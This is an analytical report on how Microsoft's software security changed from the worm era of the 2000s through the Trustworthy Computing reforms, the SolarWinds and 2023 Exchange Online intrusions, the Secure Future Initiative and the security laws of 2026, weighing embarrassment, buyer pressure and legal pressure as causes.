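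The firewall protected homes better than offices. According to Microsoft's *More detail about MS08-067, the out-of-band netapi32.dll security update* (2008), the default settings of XP with SP2 blocked the attack unless the owner had turned the firewall off or was sharing files or a printer. Office computers often share both. Before Conficker appeared, Seltzer also warned about infected laptops brought in from outside, but he thought the flaw was less than half the threat it would have been a few years earlier.

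Conficker's creators also found ways around the reforms. Later versions guessed weak passwords and copied themselves onto USB sticks, so they could infect patched computers. In 2012 Microsoft attributed 92 percent of Conficker infections to weak or stolen passwords and 8 percent to unpatched flaws. Those figures cover the worm's later years, so they don't show how much the missing patch mattered at the start.

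### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It used a flaw in the first version of SMB, the system that Windows computers use to share files. The United States National Security Agency had built a tool to exploit the flaw, and an anonymous group published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the worm appeared on 12 May. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including machines at Renault, the Spanish telephone company Telefónica and Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

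The SDL failed in two ways. Its reviews missed the flaw in one version of Windows after another, including Windows 10, although the worm's attack did not work on that version. Microsoft had also left the old version of SMB on by default, years after replacing it and while urging customers to turn it off. Howard's rule about disabling features that few people need should have turned it off on most computers.

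Automatic patching protected the computers that used it. Most victims of the 2017 WannaCry worm ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so automatic updates would have protected them. Britain's National Audit Office found that the worm had infected 34 NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and disrupted at least 46 more. All the infected NHS organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The auditors added that managing their internet-facing firewalls better would have protected them even without patches.

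### Which reform has the best evidence?

Of the reforms, automatic patching has the best evidence that it protected Windows users. Researchers measured its use on hundreds of millions of computers. Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Sasser and WannaCry all depended on owners not having installed an existing patch, and automatic patching addressed that weakness. It helped least in large organisations, which Microsoft had exempted so that they could test patches first.

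The default firewall probably did as much to stop worms from spreading between homes, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of routers and the patches in SP2. SQL Server provides strong evidence that the SDL worked, because an outside list supports Microsoft's count and a competitor's product got worse over the same years. In Windows, the SDL did more to limit the damage from old flaws than to find them.

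## What made Microsoft act: embarrassment, customers or the law?

Before 2002 Microsoft had good commercial reasons to put up with insecure products. Its licences disclaimed liability, its customers could not easily leave, and much of the harm from flaws in its software fell on other people. Something must have outweighed these reasons when Microsoft took thousands of people off other work to look for flaws.

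### Why a dominant vendor might do nothing

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He expected trouble wherever the people able to protect a system were not the ones who suffered when it failed. In one of his examples, cash machine fraud, American banks had to prove a customer wrong if the customer disputed a withdrawal. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

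Microsoft was in the same position as the European banks. *Software Liability Gaining Attention* (Fisher, 2002) reported the day before Gates's memo that vendors relied on their licences to avoid paying for damage, and that few victims had gone to court. Maryland and Virginia had passed a law that strengthened the vendors' protection. Buyers also had little reason to demand software that protected strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

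Customers who did suffer would still have had to buy new programs and retrain staff to switch to another product. Anderson quotes a result from network economics that a vendor's customer base is worth as much as it would cost all the customers to switch. Customers will therefore tolerate flaws that cost them less than switching would.

Early success in such a market is worth so much that Anderson called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational. A new platform also needs outside programmers to write for it, and strict security makes their work harder.

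Buyers also couldn't tell which software was secure. Anderson explains the consequence with a standard example about used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, and once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security can't charge more for it if customers can't check how secure the product is.

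Finally, hunting for flaws one at a time takes a lot of work and gives little protection. Anderson supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, only 1 percent of the total, and so will probably miss the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 percent, which doesn't match his assumptions. The correct figures make his argument stronger.) He thought defenders might do better if one change, such as a new compiler, could deal with many flaws at once. Microsoft's /GS compiler option later did something similar.

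This theory explains Microsoft's behaviour before 2001 well, but it also predicts that the company would carry on in the same way.

### Embarrassment

Gates wrote in his memo that "our reputation as a company has in turn become more vulnerable" (Fisher 2002, *Gates*). According to Lemos, angry customers and an increasingly attentive press were putting pressure on Microsoft by the end of 2001. Marc Maiffret of eEye told Lemos that technology companies improve security only "when they have enough black eyes".

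But embarrassment was nothing new for Microsoft. An IDC analyst told Swoyer that users had been complaining loudly for quite some time, and that it was surprising Microsoft was only now hearing them. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) puts the damage from the Love Bug, a virus that spread by e-mail in 2000, at an estimated $8 billion, and the damage from Code Red and Nimda together at $5 billion. Such estimates are rough, but the Love Bug was clearly a major embarrassment. Lemos describes Microsoft's response to the e-mail viruses of those years as "Band Aids". If bad publicity had been enough, the reforms should have started in 2000.

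One reply is that the embarrassment accumulated. Another is that Microsoft could more easily blame users for the Love Bug, because it needed someone to open an attachment. That excuse weakened between 2001 and 2003. Fisher reports that after Code Red and Slammer, administrators accepted some of the blame for not installing patches. After Blaster they blamed Microsoft, and the company lost much of the goodwill it had gained from Trustworthy Computing. Within days of Blaster's appearance, Microsoft decided to turn on the firewall in new copies of Windows XP.

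Blaster also created a great deal of work for Microsoft. Tim Rains, who had joined its incident response group two days before Slammer, told Lemos that programmers stopped writing code and went to call centres, where he trained them to help customers. He called Blaster "the turning point for us". Such disruption gives a company a reason to prevent the next worm even if no newspaper reports it and no customer leaves, so reputation can't fully explain the reforms that followed Blaster.

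Gates himself also made a difference. In Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft*, John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that before 2001 Gates had been the biggest reason for the company's security problems, because he believed that consumers wanted ease of use. After the memo, Pescatore said, Microsoft changed how it judged product managers and decided when a product was ready. Outside pressure can explain why Gates changed his mind, but the reforms went through quickly because he had so much authority at the company.

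### Gartner and the web server

The clearest case of buyer pressure began the day after Nimda appeared, when Gartner's Pescatore advised companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to investigate alternatives to IIS, Microsoft's web server, immediately. Starnix's *Toronto Firm Eases Web-Security Migration* (2001), which advertises help for companies moving to Apache, a free competitor, dates the advice to 19 September. Pescatore admitted that other web servers needed patches too, but said patches for IIS came "almost weekly". Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) adds that the constant patching raised IIS's total cost of ownership.

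Gartner had great influence on company boards, according to The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001). Gartner also advised companies to hold off on .NET products based on IIS until Microsoft had "completely rewritten" the server. This threatened Microsoft's future sales as well as its existing ones. Few customers depended on .NET yet because it was new, so the switching costs Anderson describes did not protect it.

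Microsoft reacted quickly. In the last week of September and the first week of October, the Windows division reviewed its security programmes, held conference calls with key customers around the world, and announced the Strategic Technology Protection Program. Cherry cites both the worms and Gartner's advice as background. Three months later, Gates wrote in his memo that making .NET trustworthy was "more important than any other part of our work".

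Even so, *Abandon IIS?* (Cherry, 2001) pointed out that switching web servers could be expensive and did not guarantee better security. But Gartner's advice could still push Microsoft to act without a mass departure from IIS, as long as enough companies delayed buying .NET.

### Insurers

Insurers can charge more for bad security, which should help buyers who can't judge security themselves. In May 2001, before Code Red, J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers began charging clients 5 to 15 percent more if they ran Windows NT on the internet. (One report gave the surcharge as 25 percent.) John Wurzler, the founder, based the decision on 400 security assessments of small and medium-sized businesses. He found that administrators of Windows systems had less training, changed jobs more often and left more patches uninstalled, so the surcharge partly reflected the customers' staff as well as Microsoft's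 code.

This surcharge can't have cost anyone much. According to eWeek's *Insurer Considers Microsoft NT High-Risk* (2001), a policy covering revenue lost to hacking cost about $4,000 a year per $1 million of cover, so the surcharge was $200 to $600. Wurzler's company had eight employees, and two large firms, the insurer AIG and the broker Aon, declined to follow its example.

Shortly before Code Red struck, Wurzler added a surcharge of up to 15 percent for IIS. In August he still appeared to be the only insurer singling out Microsoft, according to eWeek's *Insurer* (2001). An executive at Marsh, another large broker, said that insurers did not yet have the statistics to justify different rates. That autumn cyber-insurance became more expensive for almost everyone, and such a general increase gave customers no reason to leave one particular vendor. eWeek's *Insurance Rates Rising* (2001)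 attributes the increase to the attacks of 11 September, the worms and several large losses on computer contracts.

The surcharge probably hurt Microsoft more as publicity. In May 2001 Craig Mundie, who later helped to launch Trustworthy Computing, said in a speech that open-source software had inherent security risks. eWeek recounts that researchers found a severe flaw in Windows 2000 around the same time, and that Wurzler's announcement came a few weeks later. Microsoft's competitors could then point to an insurer that charged less to cover users of their products.

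### The Air Force

John Gilligan, the US Air Force's deputy chief information officer, had far more money to spend than Wurzler's clients. According to Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001), he said in October 2001 that nobody could afford "a continual race with hackers" in which vendors patched flaws as others found them. He said government agencies should demand safer software and be willing to pay more for it, but conceded that they were far from being able to certify commercial software as secure. Like used-car buyers, they could not reliably tell a good product from a bad one.

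Gilligan became the Air Force's chief information officer in November, with a technology budget of $6 billion a year. By March 2002 he had told senior Microsoft executives that the company could lose the Air Force as a customer. The threat was credible, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2002), because many people in the Air Force were enthusiastic about Linux, a free alternative to Windows. Steve Lipner told Acohido, "Message received," and said that customers expected and demanded the work Microsoft was doing on Windows.

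By the time the public heard of this warning, Microsoft had already stopped work on Windows for the security push. Gilligan may have given it privately before Gates wrote the memo, but the published accounts don't date the meetings precisely. He was still making the same demand in March 2003. In Government Executive's *Air Force CIO urges software firms to excise vulnerabilities* (2003), he complained of one or more new flaws a day that could shut the Air Force down.

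The Air Force stayed with Microsoft. It began talks with Steve Ballmer in the summer of 2003, and by November 2004 it had agreed to merge 38 software contracts and nine support contracts into two agreements worth roughly $500 million. Microsoft would supply three or four standard configurations with strict security settings, and would test each patch on them before sending it out. SC Media's *How to cut patchwork… and save a cool $100m* reports that the Air Force expected to save more than $100 million over six years.

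Gilligan said the Air Force had been spending more on patching than on the software itself, and other published figures make this plausible. If the contract ran for six years, the software and support would have cost about $100 million a year without the savings. Lopez writes in *New agreement will strengthen network security* that about 50,000 people maintained the Air Force's networks and computers. That $100 million comes to $2,000 a year for each of them, so patching would have cost more than the software if it took even a few weeks of each person's year.

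The Air Force's experience shows how strong lock-in was. It spent more on repairing Microsoft's software than on buying it, and still found staying cheaper than leaving. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004) called the outcome sad, because the Air Force had sought a better deal from the vendor of flawed software instead of dealing with the cause. Bruce Schneier, in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*, was more positive, having long argued that governments should use their purchasing power this way. The Air Force got better settings and faster patching, which it badly needed because installing a patch everywhere usually took months. As far as the published accounts show, the contract did not require Microsoft to write code with fewer flaws.

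An earlier attempt by the US government to buy better security had failed. The government set security standards for computer systems in the Orange Book, and companies built systems to meet them. Agencies then refused to buy these systems because they were slower and did less than ordinary ones. The National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002) cites this as a striking example of how little demand there was for security. Gilligan was unusual because he still asked for security when he had money to spend.

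### Antitrust and the Passport order

Antitrust suits cost Microsoft a great deal of money, but they were about competition rather than security flaws. A court had found that Microsoft held a monopoly in desktop operating systems. On 10 January 2003, two weeks before Slammer, the company agreed to a $1.1 billion settlement with Californian customers who accused it of breaking antitrust and unfair competition laws (Microsoft, 2003). The antitrust cases may have made Microsoft more careful in general.

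The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, dealt with security directly. Its case concerned Passport, a Microsoft service that let people sign in to many web sites with one password. A related service, Passport Wallet, stored their credit card numbers. In July 2001 a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC about Passport. Microsoft called the complaint "replete with factual errors", according to CBS News. But the FTC took it up, and on 8 August 2002 it announced a settlement. It accused Microsoft of making false claims on four points:

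- that it took reasonable measures to protect personal information
- that buying with Passport Wallet was generally safer than buying from the same site without it
- that Passport collected only the information described in its privacy policy, when it also kept a temporary record of each user's sign-ins
- that Kids Passport let parents control what web sites could collect from their children

The proposed order banned such misrepresentations and required a comprehensive security programme for Passport and similar services. The campaign group EPIC notes that the programme had to include administrative, technical and physical safeguards, and that Microsoft had to keep its marketing material for the FTC to inspect. Every two years, an independent professional had to certify that the programme met the order's standards. The order was to last 20 years, and each violation could bring a civil penalty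 of $11,000.

Microsoft did not admit breaking the law, but Brad Smith, its general counsel, said "in hindsight we wish we had held ourselves to an even higher bar". Microsoft promised to document the programme, hire an outside firm to review it, and give Passport's managers more training. By then it had changed its privacy statement and some of its advertising.

The FTC's order on Passport is the best evidence that the law affected Microsoft's security in these years. The company might have improved Passport anyway, but Trustworthy Computing had not required it to let outsiders certify its work, and Gates's memo set no penalty for failure. The FTC also acted even though neither it nor Microsoft knew of a breach.

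The order had two weaknesses. First, the FTC had based its case on false promises, so the order did not cover Windows, IIS or SQL Server, and a company that promised less would have given the FTC less to object to. Second, Microsoft had to hire the auditor. Anderson had warned the year before that vendors who pay for their own evaluations look for the most lenient evaluator. He reported that such an arrangement had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

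The FTC first approached Microsoft in August 2001, five months before Gates's memo. Gates made privacy one of the memo's three goals, so the inquiry may have influenced that part. The inquiry is less likely to have led Microsoft to stop work on Windows, which the FTC was not investigating.

### Liability proposals and the California suit

In the week before Gates's memo, the National Research Council published its review of a decade of reports on computer security. The council found that market incentives had failed and told policy makers to "consider legislative responses". One option was to make vendors and the operators of computer systems more liable for breaches. Fisher overstated this by writing that the report called on the government to punish vendors whose software attackers had breached. eWeek's *Study* correctly noted that the report proposed no specific sanctions.

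Experts told Fisher that broad regulation would be hard to introduce, politically and technically. Jeffrey Hunker, a former White House security official, expected reform to come through lawsuits. But Chris Wysopal of the security firm @Stake argued that a court can't hold a vendor liable for insecure software until someone defines "secure".

The suit that Hunker expected came on 30 September 2003, seven weeks after Blaster appeared. Marcy Hamilton, a Los Angeles film editor who said hackers had stolen her identity, sued Microsoft on behalf of all consumers with similar claims. Her lawyer argued that people had little choice but to use Windows, which ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers, so selling it with poor security was an unfair business practice. Krim (2003), in *Suit Holds Microsoft Responsible for Worm Holes*, called this a new approach. Directions on Microsoft's *Security,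 Patents Occupy Legal Front* (2003) describes the suit as the first challenge to Microsoft's licence terms since the monopoly ruling.

Hamilton also complained that ordinary people couldn't understand Microsoft's security bulletins, while attackers used them to find flaws, as had happened with Blaster. But if Microsoft had said nothing, customers would have been unable to protect themselves. Microsoft replied that criminals, not its software, had caused the damage.

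A week before the suit, a group of security executives published a position paper, *CyberInsecurity*. *CyberInsecurity* argued that so many computers ran Microsoft's software that a single attack could do damage on a national scale, and it asked policy makers to take this "monoculture" into account. It also suggested making Microsoft legally responsible for such damage, according to The Register's *Consumer lawsuit claims damages for MS security failures*. OODA Loop's *Product Liability Lawsuits Are New Threat to Microsoft* reported that trial lawyers expected more suits.

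### What the dates can prove

| Reform | Date | Attack or flaw before it | Buyer or legal pressure before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Technology Protection Program | 3 October 2001 | Nimda, 18 September | Gartner's advice, 19 September |
| Plan for the Windows security push | December 2001 | Nimda; flaws found in .NET in October | Gartner's advice; Gilligan's speech in October |
| Gates's memo | 15 January 2002 | Hole in Windows XP, late 2001 | Liability proposal, the week before |
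| Passport security programme | 8 August 2002 | None known | FTC inquiry, from August 2001 |
| Second review of SQL Server | Early 2003 | Slammer, 25 January | Gilligan's continuing demands |
| Firewall on by default in new copies of XP | August 2003 | Blaster, 11 August | Air Force contract talks, from that summer |
| Monthly patches and SP2 announced | 9 October 2003 | Blaster | *CyberInsecurity* and the California suit, late September |
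| SDL launched | July 2004 | Slammer; Blaster; Sasser, April 2004 | Air Force talks; California suit |

Dates can rule out a cause that came too late. The National Research Council's proposal can't have started the Windows push, because Lipner's team had planned it the month before. The California suit can't explain the firewall decision, which Microsoft had made about six weeks earlier. The suit came nine days before Ballmer announced monthly patches and SP2, so it might have hurried the announcement, but Microsoft can hardly have planned both changes in nine days.

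Pressures that arrived together are much harder to separate. Nimda and Gartner's advice came a day apart, and the advice was itself a response to the worms. A worm can produce bad headlines, angry customers, support costs and lawsuits at once, so a reform that follows it could be a response to any of them. A company may also act on a threat that never becomes public, or act early to prevent one, so fear of future liability could have influenced Microsoft without appearing in the table.

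Microsoft's own explanations don't settle the matter either. Gates and Lipner both cited customers, but any company would rather say it listens to customers than say it fears critics or the courts.

The most plausible explanation combines the worms with buyer pressure. The Love Bug had embarrassed Microsoft without producing a costly reform. By the end of 2001, the company was also trying to sell .NET to customers who could refuse it, and a leading adviser was telling them to wait. Buyer pressure would explain why Microsoft began with .NET and its server products, where it had real competitors, and left the firewall off in Windows XP, where it had few, until Blaster hit home users. But the order of the reforms also fits a simpler explanation, that Microsoft repaired whatever a worm had just attacked. Code Red and Slammer mainly hit servers, and Blaster hit desktops.

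The law mattered least for Windows in these years. No court or agency had ordered Microsoft to make Windows more secure, and the liability proposals were still vague when the main reforms began.

### Vendors that no worm had embarrassed

Other software companies used similar licences and sold to some of the same customers. If customer pressure or fear of liability had been enough, these companies should have reformed their security at about the same time as Microsoft, even if no worm like Code Red had hit their products.

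Oracle, Microsoft's main competitor in databases, is the best comparison. It took security seriously enough to have a chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, by March 2002, when she and Gilligan were both listed as witnesses for a congressional hearing (House Military Readiness Subcommittee, *Fiscal Year 2003 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2002). Gilligan's complaints about daily flaws covered Oracle, Cisco and Linux as well as Microsoft, but after reaching his agreement with Microsoft, he was still hoping for a similar one with Oracle. In Litchfield's list, reported flaws in Oracle's database rose steeply from 2003 on, while those in Microsoft's SQL Server fell.

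This suggests that pressure from a large customer had less effect without a worm to reinforce it. But the comparison covers only two companies, and the number of reported flaws depends partly on how hard researchers look. Slammer also gave Microsoft a reason to review SQL Server again, and Oracle had no comparable emergency.

Lemos names Adobe, Apple, Google and Oracle as companies that later followed Microsoft's path. In January 2012 he wrote that attackers were now scrutinizing other companies' products as closely as Microsoft's, which fits Maiffret's view that companies wait until they are publicly embarrassed. But these companies could also copy a method that Microsoft had already tested and, from 2008, explained in a free guide. That made reform easier for them than it had been for Microsoft, so they may have needed less pressure to start.

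## Did the change last?

In September 2014 Microsoft closed Trustworthy Computing as a separate business unit. Some of its staff lost their jobs in a round of 2,100 layoffs, and most of the others moved to the Cloud and Enterprise Division or the legal department, according to SecurityWeek. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reported that some security experts feared Microsoft was losing interest in security.

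In Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014), Scott Charney, who led the group, defended the change and said he had designed it himself. He argued that security processes made for boxed products released every three years were "not sufficient" for cloud services, which Microsoft ran on its own computers and changed all the time. His team would still run the SDL for the whole company, but from inside the division that built the cloud.

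Charney had a point, since a final review of up to six weeks makes no sense for a service that changes every few days. But the move made the security team less independent, because it now belonged to a division that needed to release cloud features quickly. A few years later, the executive in charge of security for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, also oversaw the Security Response Center, which had once belonged to marketing.

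### The flaw that Andrew Harris reported

Former employees told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that product groups listened to the Center after Gates's memo, but that its influence faded. Managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features. Nate Warfield, who worked at the Center for four years from 2016, said that people in Azure won promotions for launching something new, not for fixing security bugs. The Center had too few people for the hundreds or thousands of reports it received each month. Dustin Childs, another former member, said the staff learned to look for reasons not to fix a flaw, or to put off the fix until the next version, which could be years away.

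ProPublica's main case concerns Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist. In 2016 he began studying AD FS, a program that lets employees sign in once to use both their office's servers and its cloud services. AD FS gives each employee a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Harris found that an intruder on the office's server could copy the key and forge tokens for anyone. The cloud services would accept them, so the intruder would look like an ordinary employee. He later learned that forged tokens also got past extra login checks, such as codes sent by text message.

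Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off single sign-on until it had a lasting fix. The Center declined, because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server. According to Harris, the product group agreed that the problem was serious but refused to act quickly, and a product manager told him this was "a business decision, not a technical one". He said the group objected that a warning would alert attackers, and that turning the feature off would inconvenience federal employees while Microsoft was seeking a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions. Microsoft would also lose an advantage over Okta, a rival in sign-in software.

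The security firm CyberArk published the same method in 2017. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020, and four months later the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian hackers had entered many organisations through updates to SolarWinds' software, then used forged tokens to take data from US government agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

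Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. CyberArk's account partly supports the claim about consensus, because other researchers had asked its team what the big deal was. Brad Smith, by then Microsoft's president, told Congress that the attackers had used the method in only 15 percent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified so far.

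Harris is the main source for the product group's reasons, and he now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike. But three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned him. His warnings are therefore well established, though the product group's commercial motive is somewhat less certain.

### The theft of government e-mail in 2023

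In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud e-mail service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the theft to Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese government.

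The hackers forged tokens again, but this time they used one of Microsoft's own keys. It dated from 2016 and belonged to the sign-in system for consumer accounts. Microsoft replaced the keys in its business system automatically, but still replaced the consumer keys by hand. In 2021 this manual work led to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped doing it. Nobody had set up an alert for old keys, so one that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021 still worked two years later. (The consumer system grew out of Passport, and Microsoft stopped replacing its keys while the FTC's 20-year order was still running.)

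A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes. But Microsoft had published the keys for both systems in one place without properly updating the software that was supposed to distinguish between them. The hackers could therefore use the stolen key to open almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

State Department staff, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. They spotted unusual activity in their mail systems on 15 June, and the next day they received several warnings from an alert they had written themselves, which searched a log of who had opened which mailbox. They had this log only because the department paid for a premium licence. Customers with a cheaper licence did not get it, much as buyers of Windows XP were not protected by its firewall until they turned it on. The Board told cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs, and Microsoft had recently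 begun to drop those charges.

Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key, though it investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that they had most probably found it in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had called the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who think a supplier has found and fixed the flaw will misjudge their own risk.

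### What the Board found, and what it could do about it

The Board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It objected especially that Microsoft had stopped replacing keys and had not made an automatic system a priority. It also compared Microsoft with competitors such as Google, which had rebuilt its sign-in system after an attack in 2009 and kept a record of most tokens it issued, so it could reject one it had never issued. Much of this comparison rests on what the competitors told the Board about themselves. But Microsoft already replaced its business keys automatically, so it clearly knew how to automate the process.

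The Board quoted Gates's 2002 memo and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It recommended that the chief executive and directors publish a plan with deadlines and hold senior managers to it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had substantially improved, much as the company had done for Windows in 2002.

These were only recommendations. The Board brought together government officials and industry experts to investigate major incidents and advise the president and the secretary of homeland security, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains. It could not fine a company, order changes or compel anyone to testify. In the Board's view, Microsoft cooperated fully, although it cited attorney-client privilege when asked how it was deciding whether to correct its statement. The Board got the correction by continuing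 to ask. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, so that group could not check whether Microsoft had followed the advice.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, three months after the government ordered the Board's review and before the Board had reported. The programme covers six areas, including protecting keys and user identities, separating networks, and detecting attacks faster. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had broken into its corporate e-mail, and it later admitted that they had also reached some of its source code.

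After the Board's report, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "Do security". Gates had written almost the same thing 22 years earlier. This time Microsoft also said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. According to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*, every employee now has a security goal that counts in performance reviews. These changes address the complaint that people were paid only for new features. But after the 2002 memo Microsoft had also changed how it judged product managers, and by 2016 that change had evidently worn off, at least in Azure.

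Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 work years, more than 20 times Lipner's estimate for the Windows security push. A Portuguese press release, Lift's *Microsoft reforça segurança digital com novas capacidades para proteger clientes* (2026), raises the figure to 35,000 engineers. Microsoft calls the programme the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects an earlier version of this claim because Microsoft did not halt work on its main products as it had in 2002. The 34,000 figure may include security work the engineers would have done anyway, so it is less clear evidence of extra effort than the visible delay to Windows Server 2003.

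The latest results are in Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds some figures:

- 99.97 percent of combinations of user and device at Microsoft had a login method that resists phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords).
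- Microsoft had shut down 1.4 million unused applications and removed public access from more than 732,000 resources.
- A new AI system looked for combinations of weaknesses like the one behind the 2023 theft, and Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of its findings.

Microsoft chose these measures and did the counting itself. They measure work done, so they would look just as good if hackers were inside the network today.

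In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint Server, a document-sharing program that customers run on their own machines. Microsoft had issued patches on 8 July, but they did not fully remove the flaws. Customers who had installed them promptly were still exposed, and Microsoft had to release new patches about two weeks later. Critics of automatic patching had worried about this kind of faulty repair in 2003. The attacks don't show that the new programme failed in the cloud, where Microsoft had concentrated its efforts.

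### What survived and what decayed

The reforms that lasted were mostly the ones that kept working without anyone choosing them again. Windows still comes with its firewall on and installs patches automatically. The first SharePoint patches came out on the second Tuesday of the month, the schedule Ballmer announced in 2003. The SDL is still mandatory, and its compiler protections work even when programmers aren't thinking about security. Removing any of these would require someone at Microsoft to propose making customers less safe.

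The signing keys are a good test of this explanation, because Microsoft replaced business keys automatically and consumer keys manually. The automatic replacement continued, but engineers stopped the manual replacement after it caused an outage. They could do so simply to avoid another outage, without having to argue that a key should last for seven years.

Gates's instruction to choose security over features was much more fragile, because managers had to apply it in every dispute. A lost contract or a late product is easy to see, while a break-in may never happen. In 2002 the worms had made the danger obvious to customers as well as managers. But forged tokens leave few traces, so customers could not press Microsoft to fix a flaw they had never heard of. The federal government had the most to lose from the flaw Harris had found, yet the product group cited the government's convenience as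 a reason not to warn anyone.

Microsoft also suffered little financially for being wrong. ProPublica notes that it won a share of the Pentagon's cloud business after SolarWinds, and that its share price more than doubled in the three and a half years after the attack became public. Most of that rise came from the success of its cloud and AI products, but investors clearly weren't punishing it for poor security. Nick DiCola, Harris's former manager, said that customers who choose a product in a new market tend to keep buying it forever. In 2001, Anderson had described the same incentive to win customers early.

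Defaults can become outdated too, because they protect only against the dangers people anticipated when they set them. For years, Microsoft left the old file-sharing system enabled by default, and WannaCry exploited it. The move to the cloud required new defaults, such as free logs, but Microsoft did not provide them until after a theft. The evidence on priorities is also one-sided, because reporters and investigators study failures, and we rarely hear about disputes at Microsoft that the security team won.

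### What the law requires in 2026

Until recently, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly by choice, as Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) points out. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is changing this for hardware and software sold in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident affecting a product. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

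| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national response team and normally also to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. These duties would have done little against Slammer, because Microsoft had announced the flaw it exploited six months before the worm appeared. They are more useful against attackers who quietly exploit an unknown flaw.

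The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026), and national authorities will enforce them. Products must then have secure default settings and, where practical, automatic security updates that are on unless the owner turns them off. This goes further than SP2, which only asked owners to turn updates on. But products already on the market by that date are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, and cloud services that are not part of a product come under a separate EU law. The Act will therefore mostly strengthen defaults and updates, which had lasted at Microsoft without it.

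The United States has moved the other way. In September 2022, after SolarWinds and other attacks, the White House told federal agencies to buy software only from vendors who declared that they followed certain secure development practices. The government approved a standard form for these declarations in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The Trump administration dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts, then cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the requirement "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides what to demand, and may still use the form.

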